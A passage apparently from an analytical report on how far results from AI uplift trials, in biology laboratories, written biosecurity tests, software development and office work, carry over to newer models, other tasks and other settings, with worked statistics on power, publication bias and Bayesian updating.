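They agree that this would be troubling if the only goal were a guaranteed forecast. But they say the impossibility follows only if someone refuses to make any assumptions, and nobody can do science that way. Even a randomized trial assumes that one participant's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome and that the treatment has no hidden versions. People also make a reasonable assumption about the future when they expect a light switch to work tomorrow because they understand how switches work.

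The point about hidden versions applies to AI. Anyone who quotes a single effect for Active Site's trial assumes that the models in it were similar enough to lump together. The disagreement is about how far to extend that assumption, and on what grounds.

Jang and colleagues base the case for discounting a one-off trial on knowledge of why things change. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economic models that work in the short run can fail later because people learn and adapt. Researchers can study how people adapt, so they may be able to explain some of the change. An AI example is MMLU, a widely publicized benchmark that academics developed. Companies had a strong incentive to tune their models to it, which makes a high score a less reliable sign of general ability. An official who understood that incentive could have guessed which way the scores would move.

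Theory can occasionally do better than a guess. The RAND health experiment lowered the price of medical care for a limited time, while policymakers wanted to know what a permanently lower price would do. The two may differ because people can rush to get treatment while it's cheap. Deaton and Cartwright describe how the economist Kenneth Arrow got from one to the other. He wrote the response to a permanent change as a sum:

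S = s₁₁ + s₁₂

The trial measured s₁₁, the effect of today's price on the care people use today. It couldn't measure s₁₂, the effect of a later price on the care people use today, because it never changed the later price. But the standard theory of consumer choice implies that, after an adjustment for income, s₁₂ equals s₂₁, the effect of today's price on the care people use later. Researchers could measure s₂₁ by following the participants after the trial ended. Arrow's answer is only as reliable as the theory, but it let him use a temporary experiment to predict the effects of a permanent policy.

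AI has no theory strong enough to derive a model's result from a trial of its predecessor. At best, an official can list the likely reasons for the earlier result and ask whether each would still apply to the newer model.

### What would survive a change of model

Rodriguez and colleagues later examined why so many people failed in Active Site's trial. Some of the reasons have little to do with which chatbot people used. Human cells grow at their own pace, and the participants, who were inexperienced, had a fixed number of sessions and had to do everything by hand themselves. A better chatbot might help them waste fewer sessions, but these limits would hold back a beginner using any model that only gives advice.

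Bad advice about materials is the opposite case. On the DNA task, 31 people in the AI group got the materials or method wrong, while 12 of the 29 who got both right succeeded. If a newer model had corrected the 31 people's mistakes and they had then succeeded at the same rate as the 29, about 13 more would have succeeded, for a total of 25 out of 77. That would have raised the AI group's success rate from 16% to 32%. With the control group still at 18%, the AI group would have been about 14 points ahead on this task instead of slightly behind.

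This calculation is rough. The figure of 25 would be too high if the people who chose the right materials were better at laboratory work in general, and too low if a newer model also gave better help at the bench. Still, it shows that correcting one kind of mistake could turn a null result into a substantial gain. Since 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, an official should not assume that the DNA result still holds.

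This exercise partly supports Jang and colleagues, because some of the trial's findings do carry forward and it's possible to say which. But it also supports Munger's point about speed. The closer look at the DNA task came nine months after the results, and until then an official who blamed clumsiness would have expected the result to hold up better than it probably does. An explanation that comes after the next model's release is of limited help in predicting what that model will do.

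How people use the models is harder to classify. The AI group had little training, and many never showed the chatbot a photo. People will probably get better at using the models with practice, and companies have a strong incentive to make their products easier to use. So we can be fairly confident that use will improve, as Lucas's argument would suggest, but it's harder to predict how quickly.

The hardest case for Jang and colleagues is laboratory automation, because everyone in the trial did the laboratory work by hand. If beginners could get an AI agent to run automated equipment for them, their clumsiness would matter much less, and the trial contains no data on how they would do. Automation would limit what this trial can tell us, as the smartphone did for older studies of censorship. Officials can at least watch for this change because automated laboratories already exist, whereas scholars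 studying censorship in the 1990s had no reason to record smartphone ownership.

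## How far results carry over to other tasks, people and settings

A result can fail to carry over to a new setting even when policymakers use it immediately. Governments and charities have long tried programs in a few schools or villages before expanding them, and economists can now check how well the early results predicted the later ones. The early results were mostly poor predictors, though they were much better for some kinds of program than for others.

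### What happened to pilots outside AI

Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, used an unusually broad set of 635 evaluations, collected by a nonprofit she founded, covering 20 kinds of development program, from school meals to microfinance. According to *Generalisability*, a chapter on trial design that summarizes the paper, an official who used one study's result to predict the result of a similar study elsewhere would get the direction of the effect right 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predicted size would typically be off by about 249% of the average effect, so if a program raised school attendance by 4 percentage points on average, the prediction would miss by about 10. In a 2019 talk, Vivalt gave somewhat better figures, 67% and 215%, so the exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight.

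How well results carried over depended on the program. One study's result correctly predicted the direction of another's at least 90% of the time for the effects of mosquito nets on malaria, conditional cash payments on school enrollment and text-message reminders on attendance. For most outcomes of microfinance and financial literacy training, it did barely better than a coin flip. This is plausibly because a net stops mosquitoes much the same way everywhere, while a loan helps only if there is a business worth starting.

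The economist Rachel Glennerster thinks the problem is much smaller than this and isn't convinced by how Vivalt measures it, according to a comment in *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*, an online discussion. Vivalt replied there that nobody would say results differ "and therefore everything is terrible." Some of Vivalt's work supports the milder view. In *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*, an early account of the project, she predicted each study's result from all the other studies of the same program and outcome. Each extra point of predicted effect went with 0.6 to 0.7 points of actual effect, where a perfect fit would be 1. Individual results still varied widely around the predictions.

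She also found smaller effects in programs that governments ran than in those that academics or nonprofits ran, even after allowing for sample size. In the 2019 figures the gap was 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread, and researchers use it to compare outcomes that come in different units.)

In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) directly tested whether a programme's results change when the government runs it. They randomly assigned 192 public primary schools to three groups of 64. One group got no extra teacher, one got an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract managed by the charity World Vision, and one got an extra teacher on the same contract managed by the government. The extra teacher raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations under World Vision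 but had no detectable effect under the government.

The government group did worse than World Vision's even though the country, year and contract were the same. Bold and colleagues offer explanations, which they treat as more tentative than the main result. The government was planning to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the teachers' union responded by demanding permanent jobs for them. Teachers in the government group came to doubt that keeping their job depended on doing it well. According to J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, they were in class 63% of the time, compared with 73% for World Vision's teachers, and their pay arrived three months late instead of two.

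The ministry hired the 18,000 teachers in October 2010, four months after the pilot began and a year before it ended, which was too early to learn from any of this. The version that raised scores most had higher pay and trained parent committees, but the ministry adopted a different one.

### Why early results flatter a program

Places that try something first are often where it works best. The company Opower mails households a letter that compares their energy use with their neighbors' and suggests ways to save. By February 2013 it had tested the letters in 111 randomized trials with 58 US utilities and 8.6 million households. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the savings at the next 101, adjusting for differences between customers.

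Predictions of electricity savings based on ten large trials of the same letter were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, even though an official could hardly ask for better evidence. Press reports put the total savings at only around 2%. In a national program, that error would be worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity. The early utilities tended to have richer and more environmentalist customers, who encouraged their utilities to adopt the program and responded more to the letters. Utilities also started with the households that used the most energy. For-profit utilities mostly joined later and got smaller savings.

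The same thing happens in medicine. In the 1990s, two large trials of an operation on the neck's carotid artery accepted only experienced surgeons with low death rates. The results were good and use of the operation nearly doubled, but Allcott cites later evidence that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been better for some of those patients. Selection can also make a pilot look too weak, because an organization keen to host a trial may already run similar programs, leaving less for a new one to add.

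Pilots also tend to have better staff and closer supervision than the programs that follow. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Designing Scalable and Generalizable Evaluations* (2025), a guide for researchers, gives an example from Ghana, where community volunteers who tutored struggling pupils got strong results but cost too much for the government to keep hiring. The guide recommends working out who would be an acceptable hire in the full program and picking the pilot's staff at random from that pool, so that the pilot doesn't get only the best people.

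Selective publication can also make published effects larger than those found elsewhere. Nudges are small changes in how an organization presents a choice, such as a reworded reminder letter. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest US government nudge units. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, accounts for about 70% of the difference, and that differences between the nudges themselves account for most of the rest.

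Selective publication can greatly exaggerate effects even when nobody cheats. Suppose a nudge truly raises take-up by 1.4 points and a small trial measures it with a standard error of 4 points. A positive estimate is statistically significant only if it is above about 7.8 points (1.96 × 4). If journals print only significant results, every positive result they print will be more than five times the true effect.

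Finally, the effect can change with scale, as it did when the Kenyan union got involved. In an interview with Giving What We Can, Vivalt suggested that microfinance might help some business owners at the expense of others, so that a small trial would look good and a large program wouldn't. Similarly, a chatbot that writes job applications might get a trial's participants more interviews but help hardly anyone once every applicant has it.

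Allcott found that, for Opower, a randomized trial from somewhere else was a better guide to a site than a non-experimental estimate from the site itself. In that case, officials would have been wrong to ignore pilots and study their own area by cheaper means.

### Other tasks

Holzmeister and colleagues, whose work List (2026) discusses in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, reviewed 86 studies of how research results vary and found that the choice of design and analysis changed the results more than the choice of population did. Economists worry a lot about whether participants resemble the people a program will serve, but that may matter less than they think. If the finding holds for AI, an official should ask what participants had to do and how researchers scored it before asking who they were.

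Two trials of beginners in biology, both using AI models from mid-2025, suggest that it might. In Active Site's trial, AI made no significant difference in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 beginners worked at a computer on eight sets of problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten had no scientific background and answered the written questions, alternating between AI and internet-only access. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with or without AI.

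The abstract of this second trial presents its headline figure, 4.16, as how many times more accurate people were with AI. The figure appears to be an odds ratio instead, because the confidence interval is for an odds ratio and the underlying rates fit one better. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. That is still a big gain, and very different from the laboratory result.

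The gain also varied enormously from task to task within the study. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5% without AI and 28% with it. On one coding task the scores were 17% and 78%. On a long virology design problem, people without AI scored 58% and people with it scored 53%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so AI could no longer help by finding it. (They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this comparison is shakier than the others.)

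A large gain on a screen and a tiny one in a laboratory can both be real. Imagine a project with five steps, each of which a beginner gets right half the time:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

Now suppose AI raises the success rate on one step to 90% and does nothing for the other four:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

A benchmark on that one step would show a gain of 40 percentage points. In a laboratory trial with 75 people in each group, on average about two would finish without AI and four with it, which is too small a difference to tell apart from luck. The numbers are made up, but most practical work consists of many steps, and a written test usually covers the steps where a chatbot can supply the answer.

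The only other public laboratory trial of this kind seems to be a pilot from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) asked ten beginners to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. People with AI did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and wrong answers from the chatbot delayed some of them. A trial of ten people is very weak evidence, though its result doesn't contradict Active Site's.

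Tests of AI working alone have the same weakness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hold the top two places on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch's Kelly Hong (2026) gave these two and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the six met the standard expected of employees.

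Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led an earlier round, averaging 65% on the grading criteria. Benchmark scores differ from performance on real work partly because companies train their models for the test. Benchmark designers also tend to prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and they often aim to distinguish new models from older ones, not to compare models with people.

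A model with a higher average score can also be worse at some kinds of task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index for the same two models and reports that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it on software.

Epoch's results are also hard to generalize. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the earlier round in October used 11 tasks, all from one small research organization. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. Neither ranking is enough for a tax office to decide which model to buy, and the office would do better to test the models on a dozen tasks of its own.

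### Other people

Most biology trials use beginners, partly because beginners are plentiful and easier to recruit. A few have used experts, with more worrying results.

Zhang and colleagues compared beginners who had AI with experts who did not, which leaves out the case that matters most for security, experts with AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the beginners scored 28% and the experts 22%. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored 33% and the beginners 25%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison probably favors the beginners.

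Anthropic has tested that case and reported the results in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. In a 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4.5, people with PhD-level training did 1.97 times as well with AI as with the internet alone on a written virus-reconstruction task. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which 33 participants at a similar level had to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, significantly more than the 0.37 scored by those without, though even the best plans weren't fully workable.

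These experts multiplied their scores by about 1.7 in the 2026 trial, compared with 3.5 for Zhang's beginners, but they gained more points, 27 compared with 12. The tests were different, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but they show why a ratio is a poor guide to danger. If a plan had to score 0.8 to work, a beginner who went from 0.05 to 0.17 would still be far short, while an expert who went from 0.37 to 0.64 would have closed most of the gap.

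The results of OpenAI's early trial with GPT-4 were in the same direction. Accuracy rose by 0.88 on a ten-point scale among the 50 PhD-level experts and by 0.25 among the 50 students, though neither gain was statistically significant. In Esvelt (2025), however, trained biologists who used AI to predict the effects of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, did slightly worse than those without it. The difference was again not significant, but false statements from the chatbot had misled some of them. Experts outside their own specialty may be about as easily misled as anyone else.

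If experts gain more from AI despite having less to learn, it is probably because they know what to ask and can spot a bad answer. The beginners in Zhang's study seem to have left much of the chatbots' knowledge unused. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, about twice as much as beginners with AI. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of general questions, where beginners with AI scored 28% and the best model scored 21%. That result may not mean much, because a few participants had found some of the questions posted online.

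All these expert trials scored written work. There seems to be no published trial that measures how much AI helps experts in the laboratory, so officials have laboratory results only for novices, who are less dangerous than experts. It would be a mistake to assume that Active Site's null result for novices also applies to experts.

### Other settings and measures

The same model can behave differently in different settings. In RAND's early study of attack plans, participants used public versions of the models and complained that the models refused to answer. OpenAI gave its participants research versions with weaker safeguards. Although people often cite the two null results together, RAND tested a product with its safeguards on, while OpenAI came closer to testing what information the model could provide. Public safeguards may matter less than RAND's experience suggests, since about 90%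 of the participants with AI in Zhang's study gave no sign of trouble with them.

What a trial measures can matter as much as where it takes place. In late 2024, about 20,000 UK officials tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. The Government Digital Service reported in June 2025 that the officials had saved an average of 26 minutes a day, based on their own estimates.

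The Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same product over roughly the same months, and its findings were less favorable. It gave out 1,000 licenses, mostly to volunteers, and its staff also said that Copilot saved them time. But when evaluators watched some people do set tasks with and without it, Copilot users made slides faster but the slides were worse, and they were slower and less accurate at spreadsheet analysis. The department found no robust evidence that the reported time savings had made it more productive.

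The two evaluations don't directly contradict each other. Someone might save ten minutes on an email, then lose them on a spreadsheet or spend them on a longer break. But a finance minister who treated the 26 minutes as extra output and cut staff to match would be relying on a gain that nobody had measured. People who volunteer for a new tool and know that their employer is watching may also overestimate how much it helps. List counts both volunteering and being observed among the main reasons people behave differently in experiments.

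### Which gaps inflate a result and which deflate it

The research on pilots doesn't justify cutting every AI result by a standard amount. That would have worked quite well for nudges, but many of the differences between a trial and real use make AI look weaker than it is. The Kenyan problem is also less severe for AI, because a chatbot works the same whether a charity or a ministry pays for it, though the training and support around it can get worse.

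| Gap between the trial and real use | Likely effect on the measured benefit |
|---|---|
| The test covers only steps where AI can supply the answer | Inflates it |
| People estimate their own gains | Inflates it |
| Volunteers and keen organizations go first | Usually inflates it |
| Participants get training and support that later users won't | Inflates it |
| Participants have had little practice with AI | Deflates it |
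| Safeguards block answers that a determined user would get | Deflates it |
| Researchers give everyone a source that AI would have found | Deflates it |
| Some of the control arm secretly use AI | Deflates it |
| Beginners stand in for experts | Deflates the absolute gain, if the early expert trials are right |

Publication bias is harder to judge here. An academic testing a nudge wants a large effect, but a company testing its own model for dangerous uses may prefer a small one, because a large one can oblige it to add expensive safeguards. Anthropic has published large effects anyway, and its trials of Claude Opus 4 helped persuade it to apply stricter protections to that model. So there's no good reason to assume that published misuse trials exaggerate effects the way published nudge trials did. Published trials of office software could still do so, because the seller wants a large effect.

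Some differences between a trial and real conditions change how many people succeed without clearly changing the uplift. For example, Active Site's participants did not have to find their own supplies, and we don't know whether AI would have helped them more or less if they had.

An official can use the direction of the gaps to decide which results to take seriously. A null result is reassuring if the trial's gaps mostly inflate the effect, and a large effect is alarming if they mostly deflate it. A large effect from a trial with mostly inflating gaps, or a null result from one with mostly deflating gaps, is much weaker evidence. The Copilot figure of 26 minutes is an example of the weaker kind, because it is a good result from a trial whose known gaps nearly all inflate. Active Site's null result is harder to classify. Turning off the safety classifiers removed one deflating gap, but two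 others remained because the participants were beginners and had four hours of AI training. The result is therefore rather weak evidence about practiced users and weaker still about experts.

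## How much a small sample can tell

A small trial can leave an AI system's effect very uncertain, even for the people and tasks it studied. With 50 students per arm, the health ministry's hypothetical trial had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 30%. The result would be null about 80% of the time if the chatbot had that effect and 95% of the time if it had none, so the official would usually see a null result either way.

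Suppose she began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely. After a null result, her probability that the chatbot helps should be:

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 46%

She has moved by four percentage points. With 290 students per arm, the trial would miss the effect only 20% of the time, and the same null result would bring her down much further:

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.95) ≈ 17%

A press release could describe both trials as finding "no significant effect."

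### What nine successes can show

In Active Site's laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The comparison rests on these nine successes, and simple coin-flip probabilities are nearly enough to work out what they show.

If AI made no difference, each success was about equally likely to come from either group, because the groups were almost the same size. The chance that exactly four of the nine successes would come from the AI group is then about 25%. If AI doubled the success rate, about two in three successes should come from the AI group, and that chance drops to about 10%. The result is therefore about 2.4 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles the success rate. If AI tripled the success rate, the chance would be about 4%, so the result is about 6 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it triples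 the rate.

Statisticians would usually get there through the logarithm of the odds ratio and its standard error:

ln(4/73) − ln(5/71) ≈ −0.25

√(1/4 + 1/73 + 1/5 + 1/71) ≈ 0.69

Doubling the odds would mean a true value of ln 2, or 0.69. (When success is this rare, doubling the odds is almost the same as doubling the rate.) The observed −0.25 is close to zero and further from 0.69. If estimates scatter around the true value in a bell curve, the ratio of the two likelihoods is:

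exp{½ × [(0.69 + 0.25)² − 0.25²] / 0.69²} ≈ 2.4

An official who thought "no effect" and "doubled" equally likely before the trial should therefore put about 30% on "doubled" afterwards, since 1 / (1 + 2.4) ≈ 0.3. If she had been weighing "no effect" against "tripled" instead, she should now put about 14% on "tripled." The trial should change her view, but a 30% chance is far from ruling out a doubling. And if just two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the 2.4 would have been about 1.3, and she would put 43% on "doubled."

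Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% power to detect a tripling. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, note that researchers often use such calculations to explain away a disappointing result, and that the calculations mislead when the assumed effect comes from the same data. Hong and colleagues' calculation is fair because it took only the control group's success rate from the data.

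The power figure also shows how much information an official loses by looking only at whether the result was significant. If she knew only that it wasn't, she would still put 40% on "doubled," or 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95). The counts lower that to 30% because the AI group did slightly worse than the control group, which a doubling makes less likely. If the AI group had instead done exactly as well as a doubling predicts, nine or ten of its members would have succeeded, against five in the control group, and the result would still not have been significant. With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 to reach significance.

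It wasn't meant to be this weak. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. That would have produced about 14 successes in one group of 75 and 30 in the other, and 90% power. They were too optimistic twice over, about how many beginners could do the work at all and about how much AI would help them. (The assumed rates imply that AI nearly triples the odds.)

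The first mistake caused most of the loss of precision. In the standard-error formula above, the terms for the successes, 1/4 and 1/5, make up 94% of the total under the square root, and the terms for the 144 people who failed make up the rest. At the planned success rates, a trial with about 45 people would have been as precise as this one was with 153. So when success is rare, an official should check the number of successes before the number of participants.

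### How far to move after a result

Comparing two possibilities is a simplification, since AI might also raise the odds by half or lower them. A more general rule treats both the official's starting estimate and the trial's result as bell curves. Her new estimate is the old one plus a fraction w of the distance to the result:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (result − old estimate)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + result's variance)

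The prior variance measures how unsure she was beforehand, and the result's variance is its standard error squared. w is close to 1 if she was very unsure and the trial is precise, in which case she should more or less adopt the result, and close to 0 if she already knew a lot and the trial is noisy.

Suppose her best guess before Active Site's trial was that AI doubles the odds of success, which is 0.69 on the log scale. Suppose also that her uncertainty had a standard deviation of 0.5, so that she thought anything from a reduction of a quarter to a fivefold increase was plausible. Then:

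w = 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.69²) ≈ 0.34

0.69 + 0.34 × (−0.25 − 0.69) ≈ 0.37

She moves about a third of the way toward the trial's result. The new value of 0.37 converts back to an odds ratio of about 1.45, so she should now expect AI to raise the odds by a bit under half. Her new 95% range runs from about 0.65 to 3.2, which still includes a doubling. If the trial had gone as planned, with 44 successes instead of nine, w would have been about 0.64.

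The formula makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Two officials who read the same trial and reach very different estimates must have started with different estimates, been unsure of them to different degrees, or disagreed about the result's variance. That variance is easy to get wrong, because the published standard error covers only chance variation within the trial. An official who wants to apply the result to other people or tasks has to add a variance for how much the true effect differs between settings. This lowers w, the weight on the trial's result, sometimes by a lot.

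### Why a significant result tends to be too big

Significant results from small trials tend to overstate the effect, for the same reason that the published nudge results did. If 10 of the ministry's 50 controls succeed, roughly 20 of the 50 chatbot users must succeed for the difference to be significant. That is a gain of 20 percentage points, twice the true gain.

Gelman and Carlin measure this overstatement with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the statistically significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. At 80% power the ratio is only 1.12, which is too small to worry about. It starts to matter when power is below 50%, and it becomes very large when power is very low. One of their examples is a study that found a difference of 17 percentage points in voting preferences between women at different points in their menstrual cycles, with a standard error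 of 8.1 points. Polls had shown Barack Obama's total support moving by only 7 points during the whole 2012 campaign, so Gelman and Carlin thought even a true difference of 2 points was a generous assumption. If the true difference were 2 points, a study with that standard error would have 6% power. Its significant results would average 9.7 times the size of the true difference, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

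Whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect. Another of their examples, a study of 2,972 respondents, found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl first. Known influences on the sex ratio rarely shift it by more than a percentage point or two. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points would take about a million people. But 100 people can be enough if AI multiplies their odds of success by five.

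Psychologists can draw on a large literature to guess at a plausible effect, but there may be none for a new AI system. In that case, Gelman and Carlin suggest trying a wide range of true effects and treating a significant result as strong evidence only if large effects were already plausible. Published averages are a poor substitute because they carry the same exaggeration. Kasy reports that, in a set of economic examples, correcting for selective publication shrank the average effect to between 12% and 21% of the simple average.

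Statisticians disagree about how useful the exaggeration ratio is. The psychologist Daniël Lakens (2025) was surprised that Gelman wouldn't use the method in practice, after a paper that recommended it quite firmly. Gelman (2016) had already explained in *More on my paper with John Carlin* that he doesn't want to summarize results by statistical significance at all, and that without that filter there is much less to correct. But the results an official sees have usually been filtered by someone, so she can use the ratio as a warning. It would still be a mistake to divide every significant result by some standard number.

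### METR's trial of 16 developers

METR's 2025 trial of software developers had a tenth as many participants as Active Site's and a much clearer result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, where the code is public and outsiders can help write it. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code.

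Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Developers could use any AI tool, or none, on 136 of the 246 completed tasks, and could not use AI on the other 110. When they used AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid developers $150 an hour, and they typically recorded their screens.

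The tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026), in a post about a later trial, gives the 95% confidence interval as 2% to 39% longer. Before they started, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The researchers also asked 34 economists, who predicted a cut of 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted 38%.

The 19% comes from a regression, which is an equation fitted to all the tasks at once:

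log T = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and the forecast is the developer's guess at how long the task would take without AI. The last term, ε, is everything else that made a task fast or slow. The slowdown is e^β − 1, which is 19% with β at about 0.174.

The equation includes the forecast because the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Dividing the average actual time with AI by the average without it would have shown a slowdown of 34%. Becker and colleagues tried several other adjustments and got results similar to their main one, so the 19% doesn't depend on this particular equation. Still, chance produced this imbalance even with 246 random assignments.

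Sixteen people can give a fairly precise answer because each of them worked under both conditions, so a fast developer lowered the times in both. Every task also produced a time, whereas the only result for most of Active Site's participants was a failure. The standard error of β is about 0.08.

That precision depends partly on the choice of analysis. The main interval treats the 246 tasks as separate pieces of evidence, which is reasonable for a question about these 16 people. If they stand for experienced developers in general, the selection of developers adds uncertainty too. Becker and colleagues also ran a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times to see how much the estimate varies. When they redrew developers first and then tasks within each developer, the interval was somewhat wider. A cruder check is to count how many developers AI slowed down. It slowed down 12 of the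 16. If AI were as likely to speed a developer up as slow one down, 12 or more would be slower about 4% of the time. These results point to a real slowdown in this group, but with less certainty than 246 separate pieces of evidence would give.

Domenic Denicola, a participant who maintains jsdom, which imitates much of a web browser in code, did 9 of his 19 tasks with AI. One of those 9 took 4 hours and 7 minutes instead of the expected 30 minutes, and another took 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of an hour. Together they took more than a quarter of his time in the study. He wondered whether METR had "just [got] unlucky," then noticed that he had misjudged tasks in both directions and under both conditions, and decided to trust the average. That seems right for the main result, but the effect of two tasks on his total is a good reason to ignore any single developer's figure.

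In a small trial, one person can change the result for a subgroup. Becker and colleagues split the tasks by how much experience the developer had with Cursor. Only one developer was recorded as having more than 50 hours, and he appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer corrected his own figure to more than 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and adding him to the group reduced the apparent speedup to roughly zero, which removed the apparent evidence that AI helps people once they have learned to use it. The researchers had warned that the trial was too small for conclusions of this kind, and the same limit applies to their list of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found some evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects and unreliable AI output.

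In a post about how it presented the trial, METR (2025) writes that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a more robust conclusion than its headline finding that AI slows developers down. The data support this, since the measured effect is only about two standard errors from zero but about five from the 20% speedup that developers believed they had experienced, leaving aside the uncertainty in that belief. METR led with the slowdown anyway, partly because it worried about playing down a result that conflicted with its own expectations. That was reasonable, but officials who remember only one finding should remember that people are bad at estimating the speedup, because it bears directly on any government that measures the benefits of AI by asking its staff.

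### From 16 developers to developers in general

The interval of 2% to 39% applies to experienced developers working on large projects they know well. An official who wants to know whether the AI tools of early 2025 slowed developers down in general needs an average over many settings, and METR studied only one.

van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman (2024), in *Meta-analysis with a single study*, describe a way to handle this. They split a trial's estimate b into three parts:

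b = μ + u + ε

Here μ is the average effect across similar studies, u is how far this study's true effect differs from that average, and ε is sampling error. The standard deviation of u, τ, measures how much true effects vary between studies. One trial isn't enough to estimate τ, because there is no other trial to compare it with. People who quote a single trial's interval as if it applied everywhere are assuming, usually without noticing, that τ is zero.

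Van Zwet and colleagues fitted their model to 18,368 medical trials from 1,635 meta-analyses (studies that combine several trials of the same treatment), then simulated a copy of the collection in which they knew the true effects. The usual 95% interval from one trial contained the average effect across similar trials only 82% of the time, and only 63% of the time when the trial's result was significant. To correct this, they borrowed ranges of plausible values for both τ and μ from the whole collection, which raised the figure to 93% or 94%.

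Developers and patients are very different, but the same arithmetic works for METR's trial. Typical values of τ on the log scale are about 0.22 for medical trials and 0.31 for economic ones. Assume also that the official had no view beforehand about which way the average effect went. The probability of an average slowdown then depends on how many standard deviations 0.174 is above zero:

| Assumed between-study variation (τ) | Calculation | Chance that the average effect is a slowdown |
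|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 / 0.08 ≈ 2.2 | 99% |
| 0.22, as in medical trials | 0.174 / √(0.08² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.74 | 77% |
| 0.31, as in economic trials | 0.174 / √(0.08² + 0.31²) ≈ 0.54 | 71% |

After allowing for uncertainty about τ itself, the probability is roughly 70% to 80%, not the near-certainty it first appeared to be. The result of a new trial in a different setting would be even harder to predict. If τ is 0.22, that trial could plausibly find anything from AI cutting the time by more than a third to AI more than doubling it, even if the models had not changed.

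Similarly, under the updating formula, the trial should change an official's view of developers like METR's more than her view of the average across settings. Suppose she believed the developers' forecast that AI would cut task time by 24%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale. For developers like METR's, w is about 0.93, and she should expect a slowdown of around 15%. For the average across settings, w falls to 0.62 if τ is 0.22, and she should expect almost no effect. If τ is 0.31, she should still expect AI to save about 6% of the time.

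### How far to trust the borrowed figures

All this depends on a number taken from other fields. Röver and Friede (2025), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, warn that prior assumptions matter more, and need particular care, when there is only one study. There are at least three reasons to be suspicious of the assumptions used here.

The first concerns units. Van Zwet and colleagues measure numerical outcomes in standard deviations, while METR's effect is a change in the logarithm of time. METR's standard error implies that the log times of similar tasks had a standard deviation of about 0.62. If the borrowed values of τ are in standard deviations, converting them to log time reduces them to about 0.14 and 0.19 and raises the chance of an average slowdown to between 80% and 86%.

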